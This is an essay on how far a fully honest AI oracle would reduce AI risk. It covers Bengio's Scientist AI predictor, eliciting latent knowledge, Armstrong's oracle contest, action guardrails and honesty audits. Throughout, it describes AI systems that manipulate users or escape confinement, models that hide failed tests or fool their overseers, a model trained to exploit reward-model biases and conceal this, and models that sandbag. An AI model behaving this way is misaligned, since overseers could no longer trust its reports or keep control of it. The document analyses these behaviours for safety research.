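# What a fully honest AI oracle would and would not achieve for AI safety

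## What an honest oracle is and what the question assumes

An AI oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have long discussed oracles as a cautious way to use a system that may be far more capable than people. Their main concern is agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions over many steps to reach a goal. A very capable agent could do irreversible damage if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. An oracle seems to leave the decisions with people because it only answers questions.

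But people act on answers, so an oracle that chose its answers for their effects could change the world through its users almost as effectively as an agent could by acting directly. If someone had a capable oracle whose answers were fully honest, how much of the danger from advanced AI would that remove?

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The name "oracle" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala. In "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to confine an oracle physically, ways to measure its accuracy, and the psychological weaknesses it might exploit in the people questioning it. They concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act.

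Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with other types of AI, which Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. A tool is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", a definition from the book that a reader quotes in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*. For a malaria vaccine, an oracle would describe a molecule and how to make it, while a genie would make a batch on command and stop. A sovereign would decide for itself that malaria should end and run the campaign. A program that computes how a protein folds is a tool.

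These types overlap. According to Bostrom, each could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately bring about, and an oracle that writes out a blueprint has done much of a genie's work. Arbital's *Oracle* classes oracles as a kind of genie. Grace prefers two scales, how far a system acts on preferences and how much say people keep, and finds that oracles have no single place on them because some are tools and others are highly constrained agents.

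Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that every oracle is really the constrained agent. To answer hard questions well, a system has to pick the few correct beliefs out of an enormous number of possible ones, and it has to decide what to compute and what to find out. Yudkowsky counts that as pursuing a goal. More computing hardware is one of many things that would serve this goal, and in pedrochaves and colleagues' version of the argument, the oracle ends up converting everything outside its box into computers. This is a serious argument about what people would get if they tried to build an oracle, but it has less force when we assume they already have an honest one. Such a system only answers questions, so it does not seize hardware or shape its answers to get people to hand it over.

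### Five properties of an answer

Honesty is easy to confuse with several other good qualities of an answer. Suppose a driver asks an oracle whether a bridge will hold a 40-tonne truck tonight. The oracle's data, including the inspection records, support a 95% probability that it will. But one cable has a crack that no inspector found, and the bridge will give way. The oracle's data also show that the road beyond the bridge is under water.

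- An *honest* answer is "Yes, with 95% probability." It reports what the system believes, with the confidence it has. It is also wrong.
- The *truthful* answer is "No." Only a system that knew about the crack could give it reliably, so truthfulness takes knowledge as well as honesty.
- A *calibrated* answer might be "98%, because 98% of such bridges hold such trucks." Calibration belongs to a whole record of answers: of the statements that get 98%, about 98% turn out true. One collapse does not refute it, and a system that knows nothing about this particular bridge can achieve it.
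- A *forthcoming* answer is "Yes, with 95% probability, but the road beyond is under water." The driver had not asked about the road.
- A *harmless* answer might be "No, go round," from a system that believes the bridge will hold but prefers to keep trucks off old bridges. Here it saves the driver's life, and it is a lie. A system could also stay harmless by refusing to answer.

A fully honest oracle, in the sense used here, reports what it believes with the confidence it has and never chooses an answer for its effect on the listener. Honesty doesn't require it to volunteer a warning about a flood, and doesn't stop it from telling a saboteur which cable to cut. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the same distinction between honesty and truthfulness and prove conditions under which the two coincide. Other writers define honesty more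 broadly.

### The Scientist AI predictor

The most exact definition of an honest oracle so far comes from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put its central component, the predictor, into mathematics. They call the predictor honest when it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they define its target like this:

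$$Q(y \mid x) \;\approx\; P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement in question, a sentence in ordinary language, mathematics or code that is either true or false. The context $x$ is whatever the question takes as given. $Q(y \mid x)$ is the predictor's output, a number between 0 and 1. $D_n$ is the training data, a fixed set of $n$ observations. $P_0$ is the prior: the probabilities that the system starts from, spread over possible causal models of the world, for example with more weight on models that have shorter descriptions. $P_n$ is the posterior, which is what those probabilities become once Bayes' rule has taken the data into account. Written out,

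$$P_n(y \mid x) = \frac{P_0(y \wedge x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(x \wedge D_n)}$$

so the posterior takes all the possible worlds that fit both the data and the context, weighted by the prior, and gives the share of them in which $y$ is true. In the bridge example $x$ describes the truck and the night, $y$ is "the bridge holds", and the answer comes out at 95% because the crack has left no trace in $D_n$. For a world of any complexity nobody can calculate $P_n$ exactly, which is why the formula has $\approx$ where one might hope for an equals sign.

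Because most of what people write is unreliable, Bengio and colleagues record ordinary text as a communication act. For example, "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" enters the data as something the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025, not as a fact about the Earth. Whether the claim is true is a hidden variable, and the predictor has to assign it a probability. Only measurements, executed computations and proofs are recorded as plain facts. A user who asks about the shape of the Earth should therefore get the system's estimate of its shape, whereas a text imitator would give what people tend to say about it.

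The other half of the definition concerns consequences. The score that training minimises is zero only when $Q$ equals $P_n$, and no part of training may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. The predictor can still forecast what would follow if it gave a certain answer. The forecast just has no role in choosing the answer. (Forecasts that alter the outcome they are about need an extra rule for deciding which number to release.)

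The paper also states this as a symmetry. If we swap two futures that the past and the prior do not distinguish, the predictor's answers should swap with them and otherwise stay the same. One of the paper's examples is a counter that moves up or down one step at a time, with odds that depend partly on the predictor's own announced forecast. A predictor steering the counter to +10 would forecast "up" whenever the counter was below 10 and "down" whenever it was above. The symmetry rules this out, because any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. The paper admits that the symmetry still allows steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image. It also admits that outsiders would find it difficult to certify the corresponding property of the training process from the system's behaviour alone.

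The main theorem proves that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with about the same training score, and the second is how far training can increase that share. The paper argues that both are small because a difficult harm takes many coordinated false answers, which random error will hardly ever produce and nothing in training favours. This argument, unlike the bound, is informal.

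The paper's safety guarantees do not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Safety is relative to $P_n$ rather than to the truth, and the paper treats whether $P_n$ recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question that its theorems do not settle. The guarantees also do not cover harmful use of an honest predictor, or rigging of the prior or the data in advance. The paper does not show that agents built on top of the predictor are safe, or that several interacting predictors are. It does not promise convergence to the right answer on contested moral questions. LawZero's public announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats the main exclusions. Nearly all of the excluded problems can arise with an honest oracle that is working exactly as designed, so assuming perfect honesty does not remove them.

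### Eliciting latent knowledge

Training a system to be honest is hard when people cannot check its answers. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even in those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using a story about a diamond.

In one thought experiment, an AI runs the locks and traps of a vault that holds a diamond. Its developers watch through cameras and reward it whenever the diamond is still on screen after a simulated burglary. In the version in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one. The developers see a diamond and reward the AI, which trains it to let this happen again. Yet the AI's internal model of the vault may well represent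 the photograph. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the task as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to stay.

The natural remedy is to add a second output, a reporter, and train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" by marking its answers right or wrong. Two different reporters would get full marks. A direct translator reads the model's internal state and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the screens would believe and reports that. The two give identical answers on every training example that people mark correctly. Where the markers make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it repeats them.

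ARC tried many repairs. Developers could stage thefts that fool the observers and have an operator who knows the truth label the answers, but the reporter may then learn to say what that operator would know, which fails on any trick too clever for the operator. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, on the theory that translating the AI's knowledge is simpler than simulating a whole person. But if the AI's concepts are so different from ours that translation is more complicated, the penalty favours simulation.

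Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy can guarantee an honest system if its feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, even when all the feedback is correct. They say the result also covers the Scientist AI. The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because such training could still have a good chance of producing an honest system. It also does not cover methods that look inside the model. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial answer to ELK. Their predictor can reason through explicit statements that users can query one by one, but beliefs it never puts into words could stay hidden.

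Assuming a fully honest oracle means assuming that somebody has solved ELK, including for hidden beliefs. This is a strong assumption, but there are two reasons to make it. First, a human simulator is useless where an oracle would be valuable. If developers asked it whether a new AI system was deceiving them, it would give the answer they would have reached anyway. Second, if a perfectly honest oracle would still leave much of the danger in place, then so would a solution to ELK, which is worth knowing before anyone relies on one.

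Real systems in late 2026 fall well short of this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover truth-related information from a model's internal activity without labelled examples. It concludes that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Its method is to train a model under several standards of oversight, from weak to strong, and then ask at deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. This is meant to draw out what the model knows, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will reveal all of it. Bengio and colleagues list flattery, deception and the ability to notice a test among the documented behaviours of current models. The Scientist AI is still a specification. The July 2026 paper gives requirements for the step that separates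 claims from facts but no finished algorithm, and in LawZero's account the experiments that would test its assumptions are still proposals.

### What honesty leaves open

Two oracles can be equally honest and differ enormously in what they are good for.

Honest oracles can differ in how much they know. An oracle's beliefs can only reflect its data, so if nothing in $D_n$ bears on what a rival laboratory is training, the honest answer to a question about it is a wide spread of probabilities. They can also differ in how well they reason. One might reason about as well as a good research team, while another might settle in an afternoon what would take that team a century. An oracle may have all the facts it needs for a proof but too little computation to find it; in the notation above, $Q$ is then far from $P_n$.

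An oracle's owner may have watched its training and so have reason to trust it. A competitor or a foreign government sees only its answers, and behaviour alone is poor evidence of how a system was trained. Outsiders also see only the answers that the owner releases, so a dishonest owner can mislead them even if the oracle is perfectly honest. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a separate layer of code stands between the predictor and the public, and the answers that layer releases can differ from what the predictor computed.

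As for what the oracle has to contribute, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, sorts technical safety work into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release. It adds that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. Adapted to the case of an oracle, this gives three needs:

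1. knowing which AI systems are dangerous;
2. knowing how to build safe ones;
3. getting everyone who could build or release a dangerous system to act on that knowledge.

The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI lists three uses: speeding up science, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. In each case, the AI supplies knowledge or judgement to someone who has already decided to ask for it. If a laboratory learns from an honest oracle that its new model is dangerous, it still has to choose to hold the model back, and so does every competitor with a similar model.

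## Choosing the questions

A laboratory with an honest oracle still learns only what it asks about. Bengio and colleagues' predictor, for example, only gives the probability of statements it is given. It could estimate how likely a safety plan is to work, but someone would apparently have to write the plan first.

### Getting a plan out of yes/no answers

The laboratory can get the plan from the oracle by asking yes-or-no questions, without anyone having to write it. Suppose the plan would fit in a 10-kilobyte text file, which is a string of 80,000 bits. The laboratory first asks whether any file of that length contains a plan that works. If the answer is yes, it asks whether there is a working plan whose first bit is 0. If there isn't, the first bit must be 1. It then asks whether there is a working plan that starts with the bit it has just found, followed by a 0, and continues in the same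 way until it has the whole file. At one question a second, the 80,000 questions about bits take about 22 hours, whereas going through every possible file would mean checking $2^{80000}$ of them.

Bun (2023) proves the general result in *Lecture Notes 4*, written for a course in complexity theory. If a fast method can decide whether a logical formula with $n$ variables has a solution, then $n+1$ calls to that method will find one if one exists. Each question has to include the values found so far. Suppose the only solutions are 01 and 10. If we ask separately whether the first bit can be 0 and whether the second bit can be 0, both true answers are yes, but 00 is not a solution.

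Keeping each answer short does not limit the total content people can receive, including harmful content. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider people who trust no message longer than five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They could get five bits from each of two oracles. Each half would be safe by itself, but two scheming oracles could make the combination dangerous, unless people can check and score the first half before they run the second oracle.

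An honest oracle can still be uncertain. If each of the 80,000 answers is right with probability 99.99%, and the errors are independent, all of them will be right in about one of every 3,000 attempts. An oracle might also be confident that a working plan exists without being able to find it. It would then answer the early questions with a confident yes, because almost any short string is probably the start of some working plan, but further along it would give every continuation a low probability. The laboratory can therefore extract only a plan that the oracle can work out.

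The harder problem is to define "works". Bun's theorem assumes a verification function $f(x, u)$, which equals 1 when $u$ solves problem $x$ and 0 otherwise. For a logical formula, $f$ substitutes the values and checks whether the formula is true. Nobody has written down the $f$ for "a plan that makes advanced AI safe". The procedure also picks 0 whenever it can, so it returns the first acceptable file in numerical order, however strange that plan is compared with the others. If the test is "no AI system kills anyone before 2040", a plan to imprison every computer scientist might pass. If the test is whether the laboratory's experts would approve the plan, the procedure may return a bad plan that they would approve.

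With an honest oracle, people can use a test that they can't run themselves. For example, the test could be "Following this plan would keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1%", because the oracle can estimate whether that is true. The oracle's answer is then the only evidence people have that the plan is good.

### Answers that anyone can check

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines an oracle whose answers people can check for themselves. The name comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The genie can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that makes the answer clear to every competent person who looks at it. The genie gets 1,000 characters of plain English. Aaronson would ask it, for example, where Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 is, or which physics beyond the Standard Model could be confirmed with the technology of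 2018. Hints of "hotter" and "colder" would be about as good as a direct answer, for much the same reason that a series of yes/no answers can convey a plan.

Aaronson's readers pointed out some difficulties. Another example question was the location of the Ark of the Covenant, and Ernest Davis asked how anyone who dug it up could verify that it was the Ark. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz pointed out that people are bad at checking plans, because the plans that would solve climate change are not the same as the plans that sound good. A partial remedy was to ask also whether there is an argument that would convince us the plan is a really bad idea. Drake Thomas suggested asking for other people's passwords and credit card numbers, among other things. A password is easy to check because it either works or doesn't, so an answer can be easy to check and still be harmful.

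We can sort questions about AI safety by what people could check for themselves:

| Question | What people can check |
|---|---|
| Which input makes this model explain how to produce a nerve agent? | Enter it and have a chemist read the reply |
| Where is the most serious bug in this code? | Look at that line |
| Is there a formal proof that this program never leaks its key? | Run the proof through a proof checker |
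| Will this model cause more than ten deaths in its first year of use? | Count them, a year after release |
| Is it true that no input at all makes this model misbehave? | Only the inputs that someone tries |
| Will systems trained this way still follow instructions once they are far more capable than people? | Nothing, until such systems exist |

A release decision depends on the absence of flaws, which is usually impossible to demonstrate, even though a flaw can be shown to anyone. Aaronson counts the genie's silence as valuable because it means that no such evidence exists, but only someone who trusts the genie can conclude this, since a genie hiding a flaw would also be silent. A laboratory with good reason to believe its oracle is honest can rely on the statement "I have found no such input, and I put the chance that one exists at 3%", but a rival laboratory has no such reason to believe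 it.

### Armstrong's contest

*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 in July 2019 for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask an oracle. It used the two oracle designs from Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper. Both designs start from the opposite of an honest oracle, a system that maximises a reward and would manipulate people into letting it out.

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually it shuts down with no reward before people see what it wrote. But with a small probability an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and then scores the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

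$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and $o$ is the oracle's answer. $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle expects the best score when it reports its real expectation; $-(F-o)^2$ is a common choice. The best answer is then $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the answer.

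What happens if nobody reads a forecast can differ from what happens once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast became public, the company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error went to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for public forecasts.

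The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. They act on its choice and then score it by how well it worked. Where success is hard to judge, they can compare the results of different choices. For instance, to find the best of many safety projects, they could fund the oracle's pick and another picked at random, and reward the oracle if its pick did better after a year.

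Both designs need a score for the answer to every question. Armstrong (2019), in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, reminded entrants that a question had to come with an automated way of checking the answer, but in practice the low-bandwidth entries could rely on human judges.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, announced the winners. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle by proposing that it predict work people would otherwise have done themselves, such as future research posts. Wei Dai and a user called William_S shared the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. In Wei Dai's entry, the oracle names a place on Earth and somewhere to look there, such as a basement or a browser history, and gets a larger reward if a search uncovers a more serious crime. In William_S's entry, the oracle picks from a list of possible lines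 of criticism of a plan for aligned AI. People then spend a fixed time on that line and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its pick was more useful.

Half of the remaining $300 went to the user cousin_it, who had found a flaw. One of cousin_it's own ideas was to have a counterfactual oracle predict the message that people would send back to themselves after a week. If people keep using such oracles, next week's message may contain a prediction of the following week's message, forming a chain into the future. A hostile AI that arises years from now could then pass a manipulative text back along the chain to the present. Honesty would not prevent this, because an honest oracle would predict the text accurately and its users would still read it. A partial fix from the discussion is to break the chain by not using oracles for $N$ days after an erasure involving an oracle that looks $N$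 days ahead.

Other entries under *Contest*, such as "Can we trust you?", failed because they gave no set of possible answers or no way to score them. Another entrant wanted to ask whether to release an AI whose makers were convinced it was aligned. Someone replied that there is no obvious way to reward an oracle for judging this correctly, so people might run an AI that met the reward criteria but was still unfriendly. Someone else proposed "What is good?", but scoring the answer requires already having a definition of "good".

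An honest oracle would make some of these questions usable. It needs no reward to answer well, so it can give the probability that the AI will do a particular kind of harm. "What is good?" is harder to fix. Bengio and colleagues count "Red is the best color" as invalid because it looks like a claim about the world but expresses a preference. It becomes valid if we specify who prefers red. For "It would be good to release this model", someone has to decide whose idea of good to specify.

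### Asking the oracle what to ask

One contest entrant tried to avoid choosing the questions by asking the oracle for an ordered list of what to ask, since people can't tell what information it holds. This is a natural idea, and yes/no answers make it practical. A 1,000-character question is about 8,000 bits, which a laboratory could extract in a morning at one bit per answer.

The laboratory would have to say what makes a question worth asking. Aaronson retells the standard joke in which someone asks the oracle which question to ask and what its answer is, and the oracle replies that this was the right question and this is the answer. In the comments on the contest results, one person asked which question would have the most earth-shattering answer, and another suggested a question about making superintelligent nanobots from household items. That question would rate highly if the standard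 were influence, though answering it could be dangerous. The entrant later refined the proposal to ask for the questions that best serve a weighted list of values, but then the asker has to write the list.

Alternatively, the oracle could infer the standard. A safety team could ask which question its members would be most glad, a year from now, to have asked. That is a question about people, so it has a true answer that an honest oracle can estimate. However, this approach makes the team's opinion next year the measure of importance, and people are sometimes glad about the wrong things.

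It is more useful to ask the oracle about regret. Before each question, the laboratory could ask, "If we asked this and acted on the answer, would we regret it, judged by the values we hold today?" It could also ask which precautions would most reduce that regret. Nobody has to know in advance what the danger is, because the same check covers a recipe that leaks, a plan with a terrible side effect and a truth that starts a war. The check takes little enough effort to run on every question, and a laboratory with an honest oracle should use it.

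Without the phrase "judged by the values we hold today", the oracle would forecast actual regret, and some of the worst outcomes cause none, because the people concerned are dead or because the answer has changed what they want. The phrase requires the oracle to infer from its data what people value now, including about things they have never considered. People also disagree, and a laboratory might regret an answer that made it lose its lead over competitors while everyone else was glad of it. Asking about regret spares the asker from listing dangers, but the asker still has to choose whose values count, over what period, and how much regret is too much. Even if each question carries only a 1% chance of serious regret, a laboratory that asks 10,000 questions should expect to regret about 100 of them.

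### What an honest answer can leave out

Suppose a laboratory asks whether a new training method will stop its model from lying to users, and the oracle gives a probability of 97%. The method works by making the model refuse every difficult question. The oracle may have this information, but the laboratory didn't ask for it, and a single probability can't convey it.

Ambiguous words can mislead as badly. One entrant in Armstrong's contest had been a forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, which asked people to forecast political events. One question was whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters were thinking of lasting peace and gave a low probability. They were wrong because the countries did sign a treaty, though it collapsed two days later. An oracle that foresaw all this and took the question literally would have given a high probability, which would have misled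 people who wanted to know whether there would be peace.

Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to treat ambiguity as uncertainty and not confidently rule out the reading that the asker intended. This is safer than a confident misreading, but it can produce a number that is hard to use. Suppose "the model is safe" has two equally likely readings, and is 98% likely to be true on one and 20% likely on the other. The combined answer is 59%, which looks like ordinary doubt about the model, although most of the doubt is about what "safe" means. The laboratory can find this out only by asking about each reading separately.

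People also can't ask about things they have no concept of. A doctor in 1830 might have asked whether bad air spread cholera and received an honest "almost certainly not", without thinking to ask about a microbe in the drinking water. The user romeostevensit won one of the smaller contest prizes for a list of issues that includes a useful question for such cases: is this question malformed, and what would be a better way to frame it? The Explainer in the Scientist AI design could also help. It proposes other statements that bear on a question, the predictor estimates whether each is true, and the system can show them along with its answer. The doctor might then have seen a statement about the microbe. This only works for knowledge that can be put into words, including new words that the oracle can define.

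Requiring the oracle never to mislead anyone about anything would not solve these problems, because no oracle can meet that requirement. Suppose exactly one of three models, A, B and C, has a hidden backdoor, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to have it. The backdoor is in fact in B. If the oracle truthfully says that A is clean, the listener's probabilities for B and C both rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The change for B is an improvement, but the change for C is an error, since C is clean. In general, a true statement rules out some of the ways the world might be and makes the remaining ones more probable, and all but one of those are false. Unless the statement describes the world completely, it moves some of the listener's beliefs in the wrong direction.

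It would be more reasonable to require that the oracle never mislead people about anything important, but it would then have to know what is important to them and choose its words accordingly. That is much closer to alignment than to honesty, because an honest oracle does not choose answers for their effects. The asker can still get much of the benefit with a follow-up question: "After hearing this answer, what false belief would we hold that would change our decision if we corrected it?" An honest oracle can answer this because honesty allows it to forecast the effects of its answers.

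### One question, revised five times

Suppose a laboratory starts with the obvious question, "Is this model safe to release?" The oracle answers 59%, which tells the laboratory very little, since "safe" names no harm, no period and no acceptable level of risk. (All the figures here are invented.)

1. *"If we release this model, will an AI system cause an event that kills more than 1,000 people within five years?"* The oracle answers 2.0%. This is now a definite claim that events will settle. But the laboratory can't tell how much of the 2.0% is due to its own model, because other companies' systems could cause such an event too.

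2. *"What is that probability if we release the model, and what is it if we hold it back?"* The oracle answers 2.0% and 2.5%, so release seems to make the world safer. But laboratories tend to hold a model back when they have found something alarming, so the oracle has treated the holding back as evidence of danger. The laboratory has to ask what its decision would cause, with everything it knows today held fixed. Researchers on causation mark this kind of question with the word "do", and Bengio and colleagues use the same notation for the effects of the predictor's own published forecasts. Put that way, the answers are 2.3% with release and 2.0% without.

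3. *"What are those probabilities if we release the model as described in this document, including everything that outsiders will build with it?"* "Release" had covered both a monitored online service and a file that anyone can download and retrain. The oracle now gives 2.1% for the service and 3.4% for the file, against 2.0% for holding the model back. The earlier 2.3% was an average over what the laboratory might have meant.

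4. *"Which consequence of the monitored release, not covered so far, would these nine people consider the strongest reason against it if they understood it fully?"* The previous questions were all about mass deaths, so the answers left out every other kind of harm. The oracle now answers that customers will use the model's output to train their own systems, which will pick up its habit of hiding failed tests. Nobody at the laboratory knew about the habit. The wording leaves the standard of importance to nine named people, and a different nine might have received a different answer.

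5. *"Which experiment that we could finish in a week would show an outside expert whether the model has this habit, and what result do you expect?"* The oracle describes a set of programming tasks with tests that cannot be passed, and predicts that the model will report success on about 30% of them. The laboratory can run the experiment, and so can a regulator or a competitor with access to the model. They no longer need to trust the oracle about the habit, though they still do about the 2.1%.

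The laboratory now knows far more than it could have learned from the 59% figure alone. It still has to decide whether the release is worth an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, and the oracle can't settle that until someone says how to weigh the benefits against the deaths.

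## Auditing other AI systems

An oracle might tell a laboratory that its new model hides failed tests, which nobody on the staff had noticed. With a way to make that model honest, the laboratory could also learn this from the model itself. These two kinds of audit have different requirements and fail for different reasons.

A separate oracle takes in the information the auditor has about the other system, such as training records, internal numbers, transcripts of past behaviour and a description of the planned use. It returns a probability for a stated event, such as "this agent will delete a customer's data within a year". The auditor has to specify the event and obtain the records, but doesn't need the audited system's cooperation.

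An auditor can examine a model that is honest about itself just by asking it questions, such as "Did you leave a security hole in the code you wrote yesterday?" The model reports what it believes about its own actions, aims or likely behaviour, so the auditor does not need records or the ability to read the code. However, the auditor needs some reason to think that the model knows the answer.

### Checking every action with a guardrail

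Bengio and colleagues have developed the most precise version of the separate audit, a guardrail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described this as a short-term use of the honest predictor. Developers would place the predictor between an existing, untrusted agent and the world to estimate the harm from each action before the agent could carry it out.

Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposes to install an update tonight.

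1. People have already written down a harmful event $H$, for example "a computer failure at this hospital kills a patient this month".
2. The guardrail receives the proposed update and the context $c$, which can include the agent's earlier actions.
3. The predictor estimates the probability of $H$ if the agent installs the update.
4. The predictor estimates the probability of $H$ if the agent abstains.
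5. Ordinary program code converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first.
6. If the difference reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the code blocks the update and the system falls back on a safe default.

In symbols, the code blocks the action when

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\text{act})) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\text{abstain})) \;\ge\; \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

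If the update raises the probability of $H$ from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-odds go from −13.8 to −9.2. The excess is about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, because the odds have grown a hundredfold. A threshold of $\alpha = 1$ would block the update, since it only lets the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7.

The rule measures relative change, so it allows larger absolute increases when the risk is already high. An action that raises the probability from 1% to 2% has an excess of 0.7 and passes, although it adds about 100 times as much risk as the blocked update. An operator would probably want an absolute limit as well.

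The comparison with abstaining is useful because it counts only the harm that the agent's action adds. It works if abstaining is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for agents needs a cautious default action. For example, a hospital agent that stops halfway through an update could do more damage than one that finishes.

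The guardrail also misses any harm outside $H$. An agent that sold the patients' records would pass the check above, because the sale would not cause a death. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of $H$ to people and call it a very difficult normative question. They say a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think an imperfect $H$ is enough for their theorem. One of their examples of $H$ is the event that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down.

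Bengio said in the interview that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could end up proposing exactly the actions the guardrail misjudges. He proposed that the predictor give a confidence interval with each probability, so that the system can reject an action when the estimate is unreliable. This seems right, but the system will then reject many unfamiliar actions, and nearly all the actions an agent proposes when doing original research are unfamiliar.

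### How small risks add up

Suppose the guardrail allows any action whose chance of causing a death is at most one in a million. An agent, or a fleet of copies, that takes a million actions a day could then cause one expected death a day without breaking the rule. To keep the expected number to one in ten years, the operator would have to limit each action to about one chance in 3.7 billion. Nobody could check whether a predictor is calibrated at that level, because it would take billions of cases to see a single harm.

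Thresholds in log-odds have the same problem. If the context includes what the agent has already done, each step starts from the risk the earlier steps created. With $\alpha = 1$, ten steps that each fall just short of the threshold can take the probability of $H$ from one in a million to about 2%.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a difficult harm takes many coordinated errors, and give the example of a mental health chatbot that makes its users slightly more vulnerable with each reply. With 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, a flawed predictor would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of all of them would be $10^{-20000}$, a figure they call illustrative. But a predictor that made no errors could still allow the same harm if no single reply reached the threshold.

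They recognise this and set a second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on the excess log-odds of $H$ over the whole period of use. Keeping each action under $\alpha$ does not guarantee that the total stays under $A_{\text{safe}}$, so they treat the overall limit as a further condition that someone must check or assume for each deployment. One option is a risk budget, with each action using up a little until none is left.

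A more direct approach with an honest oracle is to ask about the whole period: "If we run this agent behind this guardrail for a year, how likely is $H$, and how likely is it if we don't run the agent at all?" The answer accounts for gradual harms and the large number of actions the agent takes. But it also depends on the oracle's predictions about everything the agent will encounter in a year, which are much harder to get right than predictions about tonight's update.

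### Asking the model about itself

Anthropic created a useful test case in 2025 for an auditing game, in which auditors look for a fault that someone has deliberately trained into a model. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the training. The trainers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One bias was to give higher grades to recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The trainers then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it went on to seek high grades in tests unlike its training. They also trained it to conceal this objective, for example by making up reasons for the chocolate.

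*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) reports that the auditing team that could only converse with the model failed to find the fault. An honest version of the model might have told them about it in one reply.

Wang and colleagues used this model and four other test cases to see how close current methods come to producing an honest version. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to be planning harm. In another, a model follows instructions written in a cipher and denies that they exist. The researchers ruled out training on labelled examples from the test cases, because honesty matters most where nobody can label the answers.

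The models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. The best training method raised this to 52% by showing them examples in which an assistant admits to having deceptive instructions. Adding a prompt that asks for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Asking each model, in a separate conversation, to classify its own statements as true or false already detected lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Honesty training and prompting raised the score to 0.88.

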